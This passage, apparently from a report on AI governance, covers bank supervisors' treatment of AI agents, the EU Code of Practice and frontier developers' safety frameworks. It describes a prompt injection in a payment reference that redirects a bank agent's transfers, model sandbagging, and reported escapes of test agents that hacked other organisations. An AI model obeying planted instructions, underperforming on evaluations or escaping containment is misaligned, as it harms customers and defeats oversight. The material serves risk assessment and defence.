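The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance. The opinion piece in American Banker was more critical, arguing that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but took a risk by putting nothing in its place. Regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance. Stanley (2026) replied in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to manage the risk anyway. The agencies planned to ask the industry for information about its use of generative and agentic AI, according to Orrick (2026).

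Without waiting for the answers, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were by June asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). A bank could therefore face detailed questions about its agent with no published account of what examiners were looking for.

### What the OCC gave its examiners

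The OCC published *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework* on 4 November 2026, using "super intelligence", the new federal term for AI. The OCC wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers other AI systems.

The framework is a resource for examiners. It creates no duties for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and soundly and to obey the law. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, a double payment is an operational risk whether an AI agent or a clerk makes it. A bank also does not need a separate risk appetite (the banking term for risk tolerance) for AI.

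The framework's sixteen components range from privacy to suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may consider under each. The table covers the four components closest to safety evaluation, and its last column gives illustrative examples for the bank.

| Component | What examiners may consider | The bank's agent |
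|---|---|---|
| Testing | The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests, according to how much the use matters | Whether 2,000 delayed transfers are enough, and who chose them |
| Performance monitoring | Metrics, thresholds and escalation that suit the system's consequences, autonomy and rate of change | Whether anyone reads the double-payment alert the same day |
| Model-risk extensions | Validation adapted to systems that vary in their answers, change often or come from a supplier | Whether the bank reruns its tests when the rented model changes |
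| Internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that controls still work | Whether auditors can reproduce the engineers' results |

Under performance monitoring, examiners may look for real-time observation of both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Suppose a thief uses the instruction hidden in a payment reference to make the agent send £500 from each of 20 customers to one new account within ten minutes. The £10,000 loss would equal the bank's entire tolerance for the month, but 20 transfers out of 200,000 is 0.01%, so the agent's monthly success rate would barely change. A rule that pauses payments when several customers suddenly pay the same new account could stop the theft partway through.

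According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may also test operational resilience for more autonomous or consequential systems, including how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and keep serving customers. This includes outside AI agents that use the bank's channels. A customer's agent might send the bank's agent hundreds of requests a minute, which a tester typing by hand could not reproduce.

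A bank may not be able to monitor language models and agents the way it monitors its credit model. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 regulates your models, not your AI agents*, a vendor article, argues that general checks on drift and accuracy miss what goes wrong in these systems. It recommends testing them with hostile prompts, including prompt injection, and keeping a complete inventory of AI tools and agents, each with a named owner and a review schedule.

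### From consequences to a tier

A risk tier is a category that determines how much control a system needs. The OCC offers an illustrative tiering method, which examiners can adapt to a bank's size and complexity. Its main principle is that controls could become more intensive as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase, while the system's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

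To classify an agent, the bank first records its purpose, who can use it, what data and software it can reach, what actions it can take and when staff should step in. For the customer-service agent, the important entry is that it can send up to £500 to any account.

The bank then considers what would happen if the agent failed. The factors in Morrison Foerster's summary include the effect on customers, the financial loss, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone can reverse the action. Money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover. The £500 limit caps the loss from each transfer but not the total, so a faulty update could cost £55,000 in the 40 minutes staff need to switch the agent off.

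The next factor is how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how much human oversight there is. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The bank's staff are nominally on the loop, but they have no practical ability to intervene when an alert goes unopened for 18 days.

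On these factors, the agent belongs in the highest tier of any sensible scheme because it acts without staff approval, handles customers' money and can make mistakes the bank cannot undo. The bank should repeat the classification after any material change, such as a higher transfer limit. The next table shows how testing and monitoring might change across three versions of the agent. The tiers and figures are illustrative, not the OCC's.

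| | Low: drafts replies for staff | Medium: answers customers and looks up balances | High: also moves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Staff approve every reply | Staff review a sample of conversations | Staff watch live alerts and can stop payments |
| Tests before release | 300 typical requests | 3,000 requests, including attempts to see another customer's balance | 30,000 simulated transfers, with late confirmations and heavy load, plus red teaming |
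| Who tests | The development team | A second team reviews the results | Independent validators also design and run their own tests |
| Retesting | Yearly | After each model update | Before each update goes live, and monthly |
| Monitoring | Monthly sample of drafts | Daily figures with alerts | Every transfer in real time, with an automatic pause |
| Shutdown | Staff write their own replies | The bank sends customers to its telephone line | The bank holds timed drills |

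The number of tests is based on the rule of three. If the tool makes no errors in 3,000 representative transfers, the bank could still face up to 200 wrong transfers a month and £60,000 in losses, six times what it will tolerate. No errors in 30,000 transfers would lower those limits to 20 wrong transfers and £6,000. When the tool only drafts replies, 300 requests may be enough, because staff can correct a bad draft before a customer sees it.

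Tiering seems a better way to decide on testing than a single standard for every AI system in the bank. NIST leaves the number of tests to the user, and a bank might score well on a maturity model for testing its letter-sorting system as thoroughly as its payment agent. Tiering gives the bank a reason to spend the money on the payment agent. Instead of testing more, managers could also move the agent down a tier by removing its payment tool.

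The weakness is that a bank usually classifies its own systems, and a lower tier saves it money. A manager might point to the £500 limit and call the agent medium risk. An examiner could test that claim by asking for the largest loss the agent could cause before anyone stopped it. The bank can calculate this figure from its drills.

### Tiers and stages of adoption

The *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead ties control objectives, which state what a control should achieve, to stages of AI adoption. The objectives that apply to a bank therefore depend on how far it has adopted AI, so the framework includes something like a maturity scale.

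An adoption stage describes the organisation, while a risk tier describes one use of AI, so one can be high when the other is low. A small bank whose only AI system is an agent that moves customers' money has barely begun to adopt AI, yet it needs the testing in the last column of the table. A large bank with 200 drafting tools has adopted AI widely, but each tool may need only light testing. The large bank needs a full list of its tools and somebody responsible for each one.

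An adoption stage also differs from a maturity level like those Microsoft and OWASP use, because a bank can use AI in every department and still manage it badly. Adoption stages are probably most useful for organisation-wide controls such as inventories, training and reporting to the board. To decide how deeply to test a system, a bank would do better to start from the system's risk tier.

### Can validators test a system that acts?

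The 2011 guidance was written for models that produce estimates, and critics doubt that its methods carry over to agents. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* argues that roles, policies and independent audit transfer well, but that the validator's central question changes from whether the credit model's estimate is accurate to whether each of an agent's actions is authorised, reversible and bounded. Roval AI is a vendor, but the distinction is sound. When the agent obeys the instruction in the payment reference, it sends the exact amount the thief requested to the account the thief specified, so an accuracy check would find nothing wrong.

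Some of the old methods still work if the bank applies them to the whole system. Outcomes analysis needs a prediction, and the bank's tests suggest two double payments a month. If the bank sees nine, validators can treat the gap much as they would treat 320 defaults instead of an expected 200. Conceptual soundness is harder to judge because the bank can't inspect the training data of a model it rents, and even the developer may be unable to explain a particular answer. Validators can still examine the parts the bank controls, such as the login check and the transfer limit.

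Language models can also respond differently to the same prompt, so a single pass is weak evidence. Suppose the agent obeys a hidden instruction one time in 20. A validator who tries the attack once has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Trying it 60 times gives her about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A thief can also try 60 times, so the bank should judge the agent on the whole series of attempts.

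The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, drew a different conclusion from this variability. In an October 2025 submission quoted by State of AI, it urged supervisors to use risk-management frameworks and outcome analysis "rather than an over-reliance on controls". This advice is reasonable for frequent, small errors such as double payments, which the bank can count and refund, but poor for a theft that empties thousands of accounts in one night, because there the bank needs controls that work whatever the model does.

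Industry also disagrees about how much has to change. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) argues that agents challenge the assumptions behind existing governance, partly because they work too fast for people to review every action. The bank's figures support the point about speed. Its agent makes about 6,700 transfers a day, and reviewing them all at one minute each would take 14 people an eight-hour shift. If only 3% of the transfers went to new accounts, one person could check those in under four hours. IBM recommends setting limits on an agent's tools and permissions beforehand, monitoring it continuously and recording how it reaches its decisions.

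Another white paper, from IBM, takes the more conservative position that banks don't need a new approach and should instead apply existing model risk management more strictly to agents. Both positions would have the bank test and monitor the agent more closely than its credit model, so they are closer in practice than they sound. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the international Financial Stability Board, offers a useful way to combine them. It recommends governing the whole acting system and classifying it by materiality, autonomy and reversibility, which are close to the OCC's factors.

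The OCC treats some principles of model risk management as instructive for generative and agentic systems, and leaves room to adapt how often, how widely and how independently banks validate them. This flexibility is sensible, but banks could use it to test less as well as more. If a third-party model changes rapidly, a bank could decide to retest it after every update, or could argue that a full validation would be out of date before it was finished.

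### What happens when an examiner finds a weakness

Unlike ISO auditors, bank examiners can formally criticise a bank and, in serious cases, take enforcement action. They would have to base that action on the law or on the bank's general duty to operate safely and soundly, because the OCC's framework contains no enforceable standards.

In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also set a higher threshold for such criticism, directing examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation (Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to withdraw the change, warning that it could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

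There is a good case for the new policy, since examiners who concentrate on paperwork can miss risks that could bring down a bank. But examiners who wait for a material loss may be too late to prevent it, and much of the earlier evidence about an AI agent is process and documentation: who ran the tests, whether they reran them after an update, and how long an alert went unread.

The policy also leaves out harm that is serious for customers but small for the bank. Before the repair, the agent would have made about 60 double payments a month, worth £18,000. That sum is trivial for a large bank, so an examiner might not consider it a material financial risk. The affected customers would have to rely on consumer-protection law, which applies to the bank whether a clerk or an agent made the payment.

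## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Bank supervisors look mainly at how a bank uses the language model it rents. In the European Union (EU), the model's developer may also have to evaluate it under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the strictest of those rules. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the chapter over nine months, and it came out in July 2025.

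### Which models and which risks

The chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread widely through the companies and people who use the models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

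The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the rules focused on the most capable ones.

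Since the chapter covers models and not the systems that other companies build with them, the bank has no duties under it. The developer should still consider how customers are likely to use the model, including what software they might connect it to. It also has to assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse;
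- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale;
- harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Double payments at one bank would not qualify, but a flaw that let thieves take over payment agents at hundreds of banks might, because the examples developers must consider include risks to economic security and critical sectors.

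### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way, while those that follow the Code benefit from increased trust.

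Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could find that a developer had broken the law even if it kept all its commitments. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

### One model from training to release

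Suppose the outside developer has signed the Code and is training a successor to the model behind the bank's agent. The steps below follow the Code, but the figures are invented.

The developer first needs a written Safety and Security Framework, similar to the frontier safety frameworks that several companies already had. The document sets out when the developer will test during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable. It also includes a forecast of when the developer's models will reach the next level of risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy.

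During training, the developer runs quick tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as each time the computing used doubles or the model gains a new tool. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards for evaluation. For example, if the model's score on a short test of hacking skill jumps from 8% to 26% at the third trigger point, the developer might begin a deeper assessment.

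The model needs a full assessment before release in any case. To assess the risk of cyber offence, staff write a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to break into banks' payment systems. They gather evidence that doesn't depend on this model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with experts, and then evaluate the model itself. They use the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

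The developer then compares the model with its acceptance criteria. For the four named risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, and the model must not yet have reached the highest tier. Suppose a model reaches the third tier when it can exploit half of a set of 200 known software flaws without help. The new model exploits 84, or 42%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 200, the true rate is probably between 35% and 49%, just below the 50% threshold.

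The Code also requires a safety margin that allows not only for chance but also for testers failing to draw out everything the model can do, the model improving after the assessment, and users getting round its safeguards. When outside testers assessed the developer's previous model, it scored ten percentage points higher than it had in the developer's own tests. Adding ten points to the new model's 42% gives 52%, so the developer treats it as having reached the third tier.

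Under its framework, the developer must therefore add stronger safeguards. It adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, and it limits the model's most advanced security features to customers it has vetted. A red team gets past the first version of the filter in 30 of 200 attempts, so the developer rebuilds the filter and assesses the risk again. It must not release the model, develop it further or use it inside the company until it judges the risk acceptable.

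The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which includes:

- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, and how staff obtained them;
- at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
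- how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random examples make it harder for the developer to show only the model's best behaviour, and the AI Office can ask for more examples. The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If officials consider the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require approval, so the developer can release the model before the AI Office has read the report.

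### Standards for a good evaluation

The Code specifies how to test in much more detail than NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It requires evaluations for the full assessment to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible.

A result has internal validity if it is accurate for the conditions of the test. Developers can support this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. A result has external validity if it is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. If the 200 flaws all come from small practice programs, the developer should record how these differ from a bank's real software. A result is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The Code sets no minimum sample size, so, as with NIST, the developer decides whether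 200 flaws are enough.

Testers also have to make a serious effort to draw out the model's full abilities, a process the Code calls elicitation. A model that refuses to attack a test computer may still be able to do it, and a single clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak. Testers might retrain the model to stop refusing, give it better tools or let it work for longer. Their effort should at least match what the people in the risk scenario could manage, so if a gang in that scenario could connect the model to ordinary hacking software, the testers should too.

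Testers also have to reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). Elicitation therefore helps with a problem that larger samples cannot fix. If the model held back in all 200 tasks, running 2,000 more would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

The testing team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Samwald and colleagues write that testers can show this through a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, the design of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of directly relevant work. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors need only one year of work related to AI. The team also needs suitable access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It needs enough computing, staff and engineering support to investigate errors that make the model look less capable than it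 is.

For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days an appropriate time for an evaluation. A developer that improves its model every month could find this difficult, because each evaluation would take up nearly all the time between versions. The developer does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, but it has to decide which earlier results still hold.

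### When outsiders have to test

As well as running its own tests, the developer must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. This is stricter than NIST's framework, which allows a colleague from another team to do the evaluation.

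Under one of the two exceptions, the developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked early for qualified ones and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published, or have since been through the full assessment and have a Model Report with the AI Office. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not make any materially different harm plausible or have any known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. Its scores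 on relevant light benchmarks should be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

Skipping outside testing seems reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because scarce evaluators could spend their time on a more dangerous model. But the developer itself compares the two models, and light benchmarks may miss the kind of unexpected ability that an outside evaluator would look for.

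### After release

Monitoring under the Code is meant to check whether the developer's reasons for accepting a risk still hold. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers should also consider monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering).

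If the developer uses the model in its own products, it also has to monitor the model there. It has no such duty for the bank's agent, so it may not hear about an attack carried out through payment references unless the bank reports it. Under the Code, developers should make such reports easier by telling customers and other outsiders about their reporting channels.

The Code also requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to any available chains of thought. The developer cannot train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow basic rules on safety and privacy. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Evaluators need these protections because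 the people best placed to find a flaw often depend on the developer for access. However, the Code does not define an "adequate number", and the access requirement does not apply to models that qualify as similarly safe.

The developer updates its Model Report when something seriously undermines its case for release, such as a serious incident, a new tool or a better test. If it plans a change to the model that would seriously undermine that case, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also sends an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe for every risk.

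Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which depend on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

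The developer must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so weak monitoring can delay a report without making it late. Suppose thieves used payment references to empty thousands of accounts at the bank, and nobody opened the bank's alert for 18 days. If this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and the bank then told the developer at once, the developer would have five more days to report it, so a report 23 days after the theft would still be on time.

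### The Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which it identifies mainly by their use. The bank's credit model would probably count as high-risk because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness, but the customer-service agent probably would not, since moving customers' money is not on the list. This almost reverses the tiering by consequences, which put the agent in the highest tier.

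Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance to suit the system's purpose. Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, as the unofficial guide *EU AI Act · Article 72* explains. The bank already checks its credit model in much the same way. Evaluators working under the Code look for abilities that could cause widespread harm, including ones that no customer wants.

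The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the credit model, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use stand-alone high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still asking for comments on a template for these assessments in November 2026.

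### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, and refusing to answer a request is enough to incur a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

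So far, the Commission has mainly requested information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring.

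OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after AI agents at both companies escaped their test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. By late November the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

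As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could decide in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

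The cases may depend on whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both incidents took place during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers dispute this. The Code covers testing more clearly, since developers that sign it agree to assess risks and track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so if the exemption applies, the Commission may have little power over a model that escapes during a test.

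The Commission also has few staff for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's lead drafters had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the Code, developers choose their own acceptance criteria. In the example, the third tier began at 50%, and the model reached 52% with the safety margin included. If the developer had started that tier at 80%, it could have released the same model without the filter or the vetting. It would have had to justify the higher figure to the AI Office, which is more than NIST or ISO requires, but officials would have had no common limit in the Code to compare it with.

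Uuk reports that three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims such as those about computing use and evaluation results. The Model Report does contain evidence as well as assertions, and outside evaluators can contradict the developer. However, the AI Office's staff still need to be able to tell whether a 42% score reflects the model's real limits or a weak attempt to test it.

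The exemption for similar models adds to this problem because small increases can accumulate. Suppose the developer releases five models, each scoring two points higher on hacking tests than the one before, and treats every increase as minor. If each model becomes the reference for the next, the fifth could score ten points higher than the last model that outsiders tested, which was enough in the example to take the model over its limit. The Code does not clearly rule this out, although the developer must allow a wide margin for uncertainty and loses the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds for concern.

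Samwald and colleagues argue that the Code should be flexible because nobody has settled the best ways to make these models safe. They want scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, and want to allow developers to use other methods if they can show equal or better safety. The Code often requires at least the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so the standard should rise as methods improve. A fixed list of tests from July 2025 might already be too easy for current models, and developers could have trained their models to pass it.

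This is a strong argument for leaving the choice of tests open, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how much danger the public should accept. Better tests can show how much a model would help a gang attack banks, but not how much help is too much. The AI Office could partly remedy this by comparing the companies' limits, since there are few developers and it receives all of their frameworks. If most companies required stronger safeguards at 50% on a similar test and one waited until 80%, officials could ask that company to explain the difference. The public would find such comparisons harder, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

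## Safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for evaluating its most capable models and deciding what safeguards they need. Several developers had one before the EU Code required it. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024. By late 2025, twelve companies had one. These policies deal with catastrophes, such as biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control, and don't cover problems like the bank's double payments. They still affect the bank, because the developer of its rented model may use one to decide which models to release and how tightly to restrict them.

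### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A developer first names an ability that could lead to a catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability requires stronger safeguards or a halt, and tests whether its models have reached that threshold. Setting the rule in advance matters because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable.

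OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI releases a model that reaches High only after sufficiently reducing the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

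*OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal evaluation in August found that Astra's hacking skills had advanced so much that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused work on the model and ran more tests. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Acting before the evidence is conclusive makes sense here, because a model may fail an attack in a test only because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

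Not every framework contains all these steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts how many of twelve policies include each step. All twelve cover accountability and updates to the policy, nine cover the frequency of evaluation, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven cover elicitation. Under the other five, a model could stay below a threshold because evaluators made little effort to draw out its full capabilities.

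### One threshold in full

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage inside important organisations. The fourth concerns automated research and is defined in the most detail. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

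If AI systems could do the work of large teams of top researchers, new weapons or much more capable AI might arrive so quickly that no one had prepared for them. Anthropic currently tests whether models can automate research only in the field of AI, because they are probably strongest there and the ability is easier to measure than in other fields.

One of the two ways a model can reach the threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would count.

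The other is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic defines this as double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The threshold requires the rate of progress to double, which may not happen even if AI tools double researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective scale would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. If AI tools doubled productivity and effective scale grew 27-fold in a year, that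 would be a year and a half of progress, because 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, and the threshold would not be crossed.

In July, Anthropic also excluded cases where AI tools only keep progress at its usual rate, such as when progress would have halved without them. The aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The exclusion fits that aim, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half its progress, and would have to rely on the sabotage threshold to address the risks of that dependence.

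Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in the previous version of its policy, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic sets out two responses to the threshold, one for itself and a stricter one for the whole industry. Its own plan includes logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and building an internal red team that finds more ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a version of the red-team goal in October 2026. It compared an automated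 red-teaming system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September, and judged the comparison itself.

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic adds that AI systems may have produced much of the safety evidence by this stage, so developers should consider whether the systems have tampered with it. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

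### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It removed this unilateral commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now commits to a delay only in certain situations, which depend on what other developers do.

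| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or will imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
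| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, since a pause by one company does little good if a careless rival reaches the same point a month later.

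However, the table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic and two competitors are nearly level and one competitor has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and it would lack strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so neither of the first two commitments would apply. The other developers could reason the same way, and then nobody would have to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

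The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by others, it must explain how it compares with its competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic also remains free to pause in other situations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic was willing to do this without a rule requiring it, but a voluntary pause is harder for outsiders to rely on because the company can end it whenever it likes.

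### How the three policies compare

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its systems. The table therefore combines the existing framework with OpenAI's newer procedures.

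| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model at release | Capability evaluations, and a review before a model moves to staff use or public release | Checks for critical levels throughout a model's life |
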